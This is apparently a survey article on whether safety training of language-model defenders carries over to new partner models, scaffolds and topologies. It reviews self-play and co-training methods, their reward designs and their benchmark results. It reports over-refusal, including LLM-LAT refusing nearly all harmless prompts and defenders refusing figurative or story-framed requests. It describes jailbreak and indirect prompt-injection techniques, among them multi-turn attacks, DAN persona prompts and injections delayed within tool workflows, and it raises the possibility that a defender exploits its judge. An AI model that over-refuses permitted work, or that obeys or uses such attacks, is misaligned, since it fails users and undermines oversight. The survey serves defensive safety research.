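# Transfer of multi-agent safety training to new partner models, scaffolds and communication topologies

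## What transfer of safety training means

Transfer of safety training is the degree to which a language model that learned to behave safely with one set of partner models also behaves safely with others. It matters because developers can train a model with only a few partners, usually in one message format and one arrangement of agents, while customers will connect it to many more.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) offers a small example of transfer to a new opponent. Two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained to protect the interests of the person they act for. One measure of success was how much information they leaked to an opponent. Both models trained only against Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and were then tested against Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer. Training reduced Qwen3-4B's leakage by 43.42 percentage points against the training opponent and by 37.55 points against the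 new one, or 86.5% of the original reduction.

Commercial agents also encounter unfamiliar partners of this kind. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard, lets an agent publish a card that lists its abilities, so agents from other companies can find it and give it tasks. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and it runs in production in supply chains and financial services.

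The defender is the model that developers train to stay safe. A partner is any other model whose messages the defender receives, and an attacker is a partner that tries to make the defender behave unsafely. Most training experiments use open defenders of 3 to 14 billion parameters. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes trained attackers that OpenAI has used in training every production model since GPT-5.2. It is unclear how far results from the small models carry over to these larger models.

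### Agents and their training

A language model turns input text into output text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools and passes its messages. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the history so far. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains defenders on such multi-turn tool use, identifies the user's query, the tool descriptions and the environment's responses as the places where hostile text can enter. A partner's message also ends up in the prompt, perhaps with a label for the sender, and this text is all the defender observes of the partner.

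Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists the usual layouts: complete (every agent can write to every other), chain, ring, tree and star. In a chain of five agents, an instruction from the first must pass through three others to reach the last, and each may repeat, summarise or drop it. In a star, everything passes through the hub. The text that reaches the defender can therefore differ considerably between topologies, even when the attacker is the same.

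In safety training by reinforcement learning, the defender model answers many prompts, a judge (another model or a classifier) labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with two main parts. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the reverse. Half of the paper's 26,000 starting prompts are harmless.

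Including harmless prompts, which make up half the total, prevents a defender from earning the full reward by refusing everything. Suppose both amounts equal 1. A defender that always does the right thing earns 2 per prompt. One that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, where its answer is safe but unhelpful, so it averages 1. Without the harmless prompts, it would average 2.

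The reward covers only the situations that occur in training. Liu and colleagues trained one set of defenders on a fixed collection of attacks, and the defenders quickly approached a perfect harmlessness score on those attacks. The 14-billion-parameter version still gave harmful answers to 51.4% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public benchmark.

### The transfer gap

Write F(p, m, t) for the defender's failure rate with partner p, message format m and topology t. The transfer gap G is then

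G = E_test[F(p, m, t)] − E_train[F(p, m, t)]

where E_train averages over the combinations that the defender met in training, weighted by how often each occurred, and E_test does the same for the test. A gap of zero means that the defender fails as often in the new conditions as in the old ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender trains with one partner in one layout, and half of its test sessions repeat those conditions.

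| Condition | Share of test sessions | Failure rate before training | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner, direct messages | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| New partner, direct messages | 30% | 42% | 10% |
| New partner, messages relayed by a third agent | 20% | 47% | 25% |

After training, the expected failure rate in the test is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 9%. The training rate is 2%, so the gap is 7 points. Before training, the same sum gives 42% against 40%, a gap of 2 points. Training widened the gap but made the agent far safer, so the gap means little without the failure rates. The gap also depends on the weights. An attacker who can choose the route will always go through the relay, which makes the gap 23 points.

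The same arithmetic applies to *Loyal Agents*. Training widened Qwen3-4B's gap by the difference between the two reductions, 43.42 − 37.55 = 5.87 points. The size of the gap also depends on how much the untrained model leaked to each opponent.

The subtraction makes sense only if failure means the same thing on both sides, which is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works and found that 13 compute their own attack success rate (ASR), generally the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful output. The works differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. Yang and colleagues recommend names such as "per-message ASR" and "per-run ASR" so that readers can see which rates are comparable.

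### What can be new

A new partner may come from a different model family, meaning a different developer and pretraining lineage. A partner from any family, including a familiar one, may also follow a new strategy. The message format may differ, for instance when a scaffold delivers a request as a structured data field to a defender trained only on requests in ordinary prose. The topology may also differ, with more senders or more relays between the attacker and the defender.

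These changes tend to happen together. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the Qwen opponent in *Loyal Agents*, the model family changed and the opponent's tactics presumably did too, and the leakage figures cannot separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues advise experimenters to vary one dimension at a time where possible and to report the coupled changes otherwise. In 42 of the 44 works they audited, the set of agents stays fixed throughout a run, so there is very little evidence about partners that join midway.

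A change of attack strategy alone can matter a good deal. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from five methods of multi-turn attack, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, then tested it on those five methods and two new ones. The average of the published attack success rates fell from 79.0% to 12.5% on the familiar methods and from 64.6% to 19.6% on the new ones. The new methods therefore succeeded about 14 points less often than the familiar ones before training, but about 7 points more often afterwards. The defence clearly carried over in part, though two new methods are a small sample.

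Transfer from single messages to conversations is harder. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used co-training, which updates attacker and defender in the same run, with single-message attacks. Attackers from the same stage of training as the defender succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack system, succeeded on 79.1% of harmful requests after training, down from 94.9% before. Comparing the 79.1% directly with the same-stage attackers' rate would overstate the gap, because the multi-turn test counts a request as a success if any of ten strategies works. Counted individually, 37.5% of the strategies worked, which is still more than ten times the same-stage attackers' rate.

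### Transfer of a defender and transfer of a recipe

Papers use words like "generalises" for two different claims. One is that a trained defender, with its weights fixed, remains effective with partners it did not encounter in training. The other is that a training recipe also works when it is repeated on another base model. In the second case, the new model receives the full training, with the same attacks, so the result shows how well that base model can learn from them. It does not show how either defender would perform with unfamiliar partners.

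*TRACE* contains both kinds of test. Miah and colleagues tried two new attack methods on the finished Llama defender and also repeated the entire training on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model's average ASR fell from 77.0% to 13.8%, close to the Llama version's 14.5%. This is good evidence that the training method does not depend on one model family.

One of the two claims can also hold without the other. Liu and colleagues report that their method generalises across five models from the Llama and Qwen families, and their benchmark results support that claim about the training method. Yet X-Teaming attacks still succeeded against the three Qwen defenders 62% to 80% of the time after training, compared with 76% to 88% before. The first result would encourage a company that wants to train its own base model, but a company about to connect one of those defenders to unknown agents should care more about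 the second.

"Transfer" can also describe attackers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker trained against GPT-4.1 succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three defenders it had not encountered in training. Results like this show that attacks transfer well between models, but they don't show that defences do.

### Why a low attack success rate proves little

A defender that refuses everything has an ASR of zero with old and new partners alike, and hence no transfer gap, but it is useless. LLM-LAT, an earlier safety-training method, came close to this when Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful answers almost vanished, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Milder cases are easier to miss. STAIR, the strongest rival defence in Miah and colleagues' comparison, had an average ASR of 31.4%, but it fully answered only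 44.1% and 62.0% of the prompts in two sets of harmless requests, where the untrained model answered about 93%. Over-refusal can also be concentrated in certain kinds of request. The defender in *CHASE* (2026) answered most factual prompts but refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language or framed safe content as a game or story. An ASR therefore needs to be reported with a compliance rate on harmless requests, ideally measured with the same partners and formats.

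Another possibility is that the attacker is weak, since training does not guarantee a strong one. Yu and colleagues, who propose a newer method, tested an attacker from MAGIC, an earlier co-training method, after 300 training steps. Against four models it had not trained with, it succeeded 14.33% of the time on average, compared with 33.46% for an untrained attacker. Against its own defender, it succeeded 3.83% of the time, compared with 10.50% for the untrained attacker. These figures come from a single run, and at step 150 the same attacker was still stronger than the untrained one. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its attacker works well on outside models, but it also finds that the defender is especially resilient to the attacker it trained with, so a score from that pair overstates the defender's robustness.

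Removing a model's safety training does not help much either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that such models make poor attackers, because being willing to cause harm does not make them good at persuading another model to cause it.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has time to adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) paired three attacker models with three defender models in 945 contests, in which the attacker could study earlier replies and change its approach. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% in the first round and 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 rounds. Attackers with more resources can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success rates.

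The last possible source of error is the judge, especially when it also supplied the training reward. Yu and colleagues tested their trained defender on 320 harmful requests that no attacker had rewritten. Qwen3Guard, the classifier used for the reward, classified 0.9% of the answers as harmful, while GPT-4o classified 12.19% as harmful. Before training, the two rates were nearly equal, at 25.0% and 25.62%.

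A defender trained with another classifier, WildGuard, also scored 0.9% under Qwen3Guard on the same benchmark, which makes it less clear that the earlier defender had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's blind spots. Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to GPT-4o's graded scale, which can still separate defenders that a cruder classifier rates as uniformly safe. Changing the judge largely preserved their ranking of methods but not the near-zero scores. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) accordingly treats validating a judge as a step to take before using it as a reward.

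A judge from outside the training run can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance when the attack, responding model and topic changed, as they normally do in safety tests. An automatic judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so disputed cases are over-represented and the labels provide little evidence about harmful answers that judges miss.

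Errors of this sort can make a transfer gap appear where none exists. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a defender fails 5% of the time with both old and new partners, and that the judge catches 90% of the failures in both settings. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in the old setting and 8% in the new one, the measured failure rates will be 5.5% and 12.1%. Human labels on a sample of answers from each setting, including answers that the judge passed as safe, would reveal the error.

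## Training a defender against an attacker that learns

Once a defender can resist every attack in a fixed collection, further training on that collection teaches it little. Co-training replaces the collection with an attacker that learns during the same run and searches for attacks that still succeed. In the simplest version, self-play, one model takes both roles, as in Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam. Other methods separate the two roles, change the attacker's reward or give the attacker a head start.

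### One round of Self-RedTeam

Each round goes through these steps:

1. The training program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak. Half of the seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half resemble harmful requests but are innocent, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. It should disguise a harmful request without changing its purpose, and make a harmless one look suspicious without making it harmful. Half of the seeds skip this step and reach the defender unchanged.
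3. The attacker reasons in writing before it gives its rewrite. The scaffold passes on only the rewrite, so the defender never reads the plan behind it.
4. The same model receives the defender's instructions, reasons privately about the prompt and replies.
5. A judge, the 7-billion-parameter classifier WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
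6. Both roles receive rewards, and the program updates the shared weights.

The amount at stake is h for harm and f for refusal. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

| Prompt, according to the judge | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Safe reply that is not a refusal | h − f | f − h |
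| Harmful | Harmful reply | −h − f | h + f |
| Harmless | Safe answer | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | f − h |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | f − h | h − f |

The attacker can also gain from harmless seeds, because it loses less reward when the defender refuses a harmless prompt than when the defender answers one. It therefore searches for harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses. If the attacker rewrote only harmful seeds, every oddly phrased prompt in training would be an attack, and the defender could learn to refuse anything that looked odd.

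The reward has two further terms. Both roles gain or lose a fixed amount depending on whether they keep their reasoning separate from their answer. The attacker also gains if the judge gives its rewrite the same label as the seed, and loses if the label changes. This keeps the defender's prompts balanced between harmful and harmless, which reduces over-refusal.

The update depends on each output's advantage, which measures how much better the output did than usual. Liu and colleagues calculate advantages separately for each role, and they found this critical for a model that learns from two opposite rewards. In an invented example, four rounds give the defender rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the attacker −2, −2, −2 and 2. If the eight rewards are pooled, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 2, so the attacker's one success gets an advantage of 1 and each of its failures gets −1.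 The attacker's rewards alone have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update then puts three times as much weight on the successful attack as on each failure. The defender's single failure gains weight in the same way.

Training on these rewards alone makes a model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore added 30,000 ordinary examples written by the original model to the training data, which raised the win rate to 38.1%. The Self-RedTeam results below are for models trained with these examples unless noted otherwise.

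### The safety theorem and its limits

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x, where an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender tries to maximise the expected score and the attacker tries to minimise it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In Theorem 1, they state that the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium.

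To prove this, let V be the expected score at equilibrium. The defender can score zero by refusing everything, so V must be at least zero. Otherwise the defender would gain by switching. Now suppose that some prompt has an expected score below zero. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the expected score below zero, and therefore below V. At equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so no such prompt exists.

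The theorem's conclusion covers even prompts that the training attacker never sends, so a defender at equilibrium would be just as safe with a new attacker. But Liu and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and their results suggest that it does not. The defender's harmlessness rate in training settled near 100%, yet the trained Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. The attacker had failed to find these successful prompts and could have gained by switching to any of them, which would be impossible at equilibrium.

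The judge is another weak point. "Safe" in the theorem means that the reward model gives a score of at least zero, so a harmful reply that the judge misses counts as safe. The rewards also fit the theorem only if h is larger than f. If f is larger, refusing a harmless prompt scores below zero, so refusal is no longer the safe option that the proof needs. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless scores zero and counts as safe.

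The terms for format and faithful rewriting also make the game non-zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret these terms as limits on the policies that each side may use. Both sides must follow the format, the attacker must still be able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless prompts. They conclude that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game, and that the actual rewards approximate it if the penalties are large enough.

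This conclusion seems premature. The proof needs a defender that can switch to refusing everything, which the limits forbid, and an attacker that can send the same prompt every time, which they also appear to forbid. A repaired proof would need a permitted defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, which is roughly the skill the training should teach. Even then, the guarantee would cover only permitted attackers, and an outside attacker need not follow the format. The theorem also assumes that each side can change its policy independently, but in Self-RedTeam any update to the attacker also changes the defender's weights.

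*MAGIC* raises a different objection, that the theorem constrains only the average score for each prompt. A defender that varies its replies could score 0.2 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time. Its average of 0.08 would satisfy the theorem even though one reply in ten is harmful. *MAGIC* instead uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would not send. The defender can always refuse, and refusal is safe, so the best possible score for any prompt is at least zero. A best response uses only replies that reach the best score, so every reply the defender might give is safe.

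This guarantee is stronger, but it also requires a stronger assumption. The proof assumes that the defender already responds optimally to every possible prompt. It does not use the attacker, and training against one could not improve such a defender.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Liu and colleagues trained four standard models and a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its refusal behaviour. The table gives percentages before and after training. The first two columns of results show harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts, and the last shows answers to disguised harmless prompts.

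| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | HarmBench, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without refusals | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

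The improvement is large on every model, though on the last one it comes with many more refusals. WildJailbreak is only partly a test of transfer, because its plain prompts also supplied the training seeds. Its disguised prompts use tactics taken from real users' conversations, so the tactics come from outside the game even where the subjects appeared in training.

Attack methods that adapt to the defender are a harder test. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly based on the defender's replies. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping and recombining those that work best. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. The rates also fell for the 3B and 14B versions. A separate classifier judged these attacks, so the gains do not depend on WildGuard alone.

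The defence carries over much less well to multi-turn conversations. X-Teaming's success rate against the same model fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests out of the 50 that Liu and colleagues tested. *MAGIC* tested Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B defender separately and found a similar fall, from 94.9% to 89.9%, when an attack counted as successful if at least one of ten strategies worked. The share of individual prompts that worked barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends one message per round, so the defender never practises against a request that builds up over several turns.

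### Whether the attacker has to learn

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed attacks with the same rewards, which helps show how much the learning attacker contributes. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts for defenders trained with and without the ordinary examples that protect conversational quality.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with ordinary examples | Self-play, with ordinary examples |
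|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |

Self-play does better in every row, but the ordinary examples shrink its lead. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead falls from 27.6 points to 7.7. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts it disappears, with harmful answers 15.9% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 16.1% after self-play. Without the ordinary examples, some of the lead comes from refusing more often. The self-play version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.2% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 95.2% for the version trained on fixed attacks.

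The comparison is also flawed because the attacker's rewrites add 50% to the number of training samples, so the self-play defender trains on more data as well as newer attacks. A fairer control would use an attacker that rewrites prompts but doesn't learn.

*MAGIC* includes such a control. Qwen2.5-7B trained with a frozen attacker gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about ten points lower. In this experiment, the learning attacker made the defender better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but also raised its ASR.

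The attacker also benefits from training against a defender that learns. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic, placing the request in a detailed story or context, accounted for 86.3% of the attacks. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. They summarise the spread of tactics with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tactic i. The number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy, 2^H, was 1.9 for the fixed defender and 4.6 for self-play.

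Self-play's advantage is smaller when diversity is measured by sentence meaning, with attacks 17.8% more diverse. Five of the 35 tactics still make up about 99% of the self-play attacks, so some narrowing, or strategy collapse, remains even when both sides learn.

The clearest evidence that a defence can hold up against a fixed set of attacks but do much worse when they are rewritten comes from agents that use tools. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a tool returns. They rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the hidden goal blended into a plausible workflow and took effect several steps later, while keeping the goal, the position of the text and the target tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a defence that changes the model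 through training, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks the agent's steps.

CODEL's attacker learns by searching instead of changing its weights. For each task, it builds a tree of choices about when to inject text, which method to use and what to write. A language model proposes new branches, and the search favours those that have succeeded, especially if the defender worked normally for several steps before obeying the injected text. After each round of search, the defender trains on the attacks that succeeded.

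The defender's reward covers both safety and the user's task. At each step, the defender earns 2 for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also earns 1.2 for advancing the task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. A defender that refuses an injection therefore scores higher if it also continues the task (3.2) than if it wastes the step (−0.5).

With AgentDojo's original attack suite as a frozen attacker, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and later reached zero, leaving the defender little more to learn from that suite. When both sides evolved, the rate fell more slowly and less evenly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The two curves are not directly comparable because the second attacker was getting stronger. Against a frozen defender, the same kind of search raised the attacker's success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%.

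Testing both defenders on AgentDojo gives a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the defender trained on the frozen suite and 4.2% of the time against the one trained with the evolving attacker. The second defender also completed more user tasks under attack (83.1% compared with 76.2%).

CODEL's defender then faced two unfamiliar attack systems that adapt to their target. AutoDojo succeeded 8.1% of the time and ASPI 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign, the best alternative in both tests. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, although both attack systems build on AgentDojo, whose tasks were used to train the defender. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training against a learning attacker, since CODEL and Meta-SecAlign differ in many other ways.

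### One set of weights or two

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because two would need about twice the memory, or a more complicated system for moving them in and out of it. They also wanted the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker.

A side effect of sharing is that the attacker may refuse to write attacks. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, it refused to write 25.3% of the attacks in a sample, presumably because its safety training carried over to that role. None of the three Qwen models refused more than 0.11%. The Llama defender still improved a great deal, even though refusals wasted about a quarter of the attacker's turns.

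When one model is trained as both attacker and defender, its attack skills can also carry over to the defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if the right prompt makes it write harmful attacks. A company that deploys a Self-RedTeam defender also deploys its attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and suggest a system prompt that blocks the attack instructions and a separate safety classifier.

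*MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender as separate models, on the grounds that their opposite goals would pull shared weights in conflicting directions. It first trains the attacker on 8,800 disguised harmful requests in 20 styles, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 20,000 harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning then alternates between the two models, updating one for 15 steps while the other stays frozen, starting with the defender.

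In *MAGIC*'s tests of Qwen2.5-7B, its own defender gave harmful answers to 19.8% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. Qwen3Guard judged these answers, and it had also supplied *MAGIC*'s training reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lead was smaller but consistent across five attack methods that neither defender had trained against:

| Attack method | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
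|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

On X-Teaming, *MAGIC* scored 85.4%, only slightly better than Self-RedTeam's 89.9% (lower is better). *MAGIC*'s use of separate weights for the attacker and defender may well have helped, but the two methods also differ in their judge, their update rule and the attacker's warm-up. An experiment that changed only whether the weights are shared would show whether separating them helps.

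### Rewards that are not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame also uses separate models, but without a zero-sum reward. They argue that an attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly can win easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about real attacks.

AdvGame gives the attacker a more specific goal. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects the request on a harmless one. The attacker must therefore make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, and it gets no reward for nonsense in either case.

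The judge in AdvGame compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, because language models compare more reliably than they score. The defender writes two replies to the same prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt, and the judge compares them by the replies they produced. A version that changes the seed prompt's meaning loses to one that preserves it. The attacker and defender then update in the same step, whereas in *MAGIC* they take turns.

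Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised form of this game has a unique equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee safety, however, because the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under such a penalty, the best policy has a standard form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the original model, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any reply the original model could give keeps some probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives a harmful reply 40% of the time, that a safe reply gets 2 more reward than a harmful one, and that β is 0.5. The harmful reply's weight relative to the safe one shrinks by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability falls to 1.2%. A smaller β makes that probability negligible, but it also lets the model drift further from its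 original behaviour.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its own method, AdvGRPO, with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. DAN is a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.

| Defender | HarmBench, ASR | WildJailbreak, ASR | DAN, ASR | XSTest, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
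| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame has or ties for the lowest ASR on all three attack benchmarks, but it refuses more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the other methods. The figures for Self-RedTeam come from Paulus and colleagues' evaluation, where it answered 82.8% of the XSTest prompts. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for their own Qwen2.5-7B defender, so small differences between methods could easily come from the evaluation.

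### Starting with a capable attacker

Defending against a weak attacker is easier than discovering a new attack, so the defender can get too far ahead early on. This is a particular problem for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the update rule in *MAGIC* and AdvGRPO. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and computes each one's advantage as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If every attack in a group fails and earns the same reward, the attacker learns nothing because no attack is better than the rest. The defender also learns nothing when all its replies are equally safe.

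AdvGRPO avoids this with a curriculum. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1 and starts training with the defender only once it can write effective attacks. The two models then take turns, switching every ten steps. AdvGRPO also normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with little variation, such as the one for keeping to the attack's objective, still has an effect.

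*Learning to Attack and Defend* tests these choices by removing them one at a time, with three training runs for each version. The full method had an average ASR of 21.8% on WildJailbreak. This rose to 32.1% without the curriculum, 30.4% without separate normalisation, and 22.9% with a switch after every step. The standard deviation across runs was 16.9 points without the curriculum, compared with 5.4 for the full method. Three runs are too few to establish a ten-point difference with that much variation, but the greater instability is a reason to use a curriculum.

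*MAGIC* found a different effect from preparing the attacker. When the attacker started untrained, ASR against the defender on WildJailbreak was lower (8.0% vs. 19.8%), but the defender also answered fewer disguised harmless prompts (87.6% vs. 96.8%). In AdvGRPO, by contrast, removing the curriculum left compliance on XSTest essentially unchanged. A capable attacker seems to help in both cases, but not reliably in the same way.

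A larger attacker may help as well. Replacing AdvGRPO's 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the defender's ASR on WildJailbreak by 10.5 points. The defender also answered fewer of the benchmark's harmless prompts (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so some of the gain probably came from greater caution. Despite their strength, AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request, which may explain why the DAN prompts still succeeded 24.0% of the time.

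### Training with a partner that helps

A defender can also train with a partner that learns to help it rather than attack it. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B to cooperate, using a method called WaltzRL. A conversation agent drafts a reply, and a feedback agent decides whether the draft is unsafe or refuses too much. If so, the feedback agent explains what to change and the conversation agent revises the draft. The two agents produce the final reply to users together, so an attack has to get past both.

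The conversation agent earns 1 for a reply that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the change that its advice brings about:

improvement = reward after revision − reward before revision

The feedback agent earns 1 for advice that repairs a bad draft, −1 for advice that spoils a good one, and 0 for advice that makes no difference. It receives this reward only if it also classified the draft correctly. As in attacker training, one side can improve too fast for the other to learn. Once the conversation agent writes mostly good drafts, the feedback agent sees few mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues first train the feedback agent with the conversation agent frozen.

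WaltzRL reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation agent alone with the same reward resulted in 13.2% harmful answers and 11.9% unnecessary refusals. The training prompts came from the same two collections, but both rates also fell on FORTRESS, which supplied none. There, harmful answers fell from 40.4% to 6.2% and unnecessary refusals from 6.0% to 5.4%.

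These attacks were fixed prompts, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker that adapts. They do show that the two agents benefit from learning together. When the conversation agent was frozen throughout, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 8.1% and the rate of unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench was 22.4%. Training the agents together may, however, make the feedback agent dependent on its partner. Zhang and colleagues trained it for one specific conversation agent, and they leave to future work a version that could advise models it was not trained with.

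## How attacker and defender overfit to each other

In co-training, each model learns mainly from the other, so the attacker learns what works on one defender and the defender learns to resist one attacker. Both can then do well in training and badly against other models. Yu and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In strategy collapse, the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack. In adversarial forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to attacks it once withstood because the attacker has stopped using them. Yu and colleagues argue that these failures reinforce each other, since a defender trained on only a few kinds of attack learns to resist only those.

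### Measuring the two failures

To measure strategy collapse, a developer needs a list of kinds of attack. If there are K kinds and pᵢ is the share of attacks of kind i, the normalised entropy is

H_norm = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

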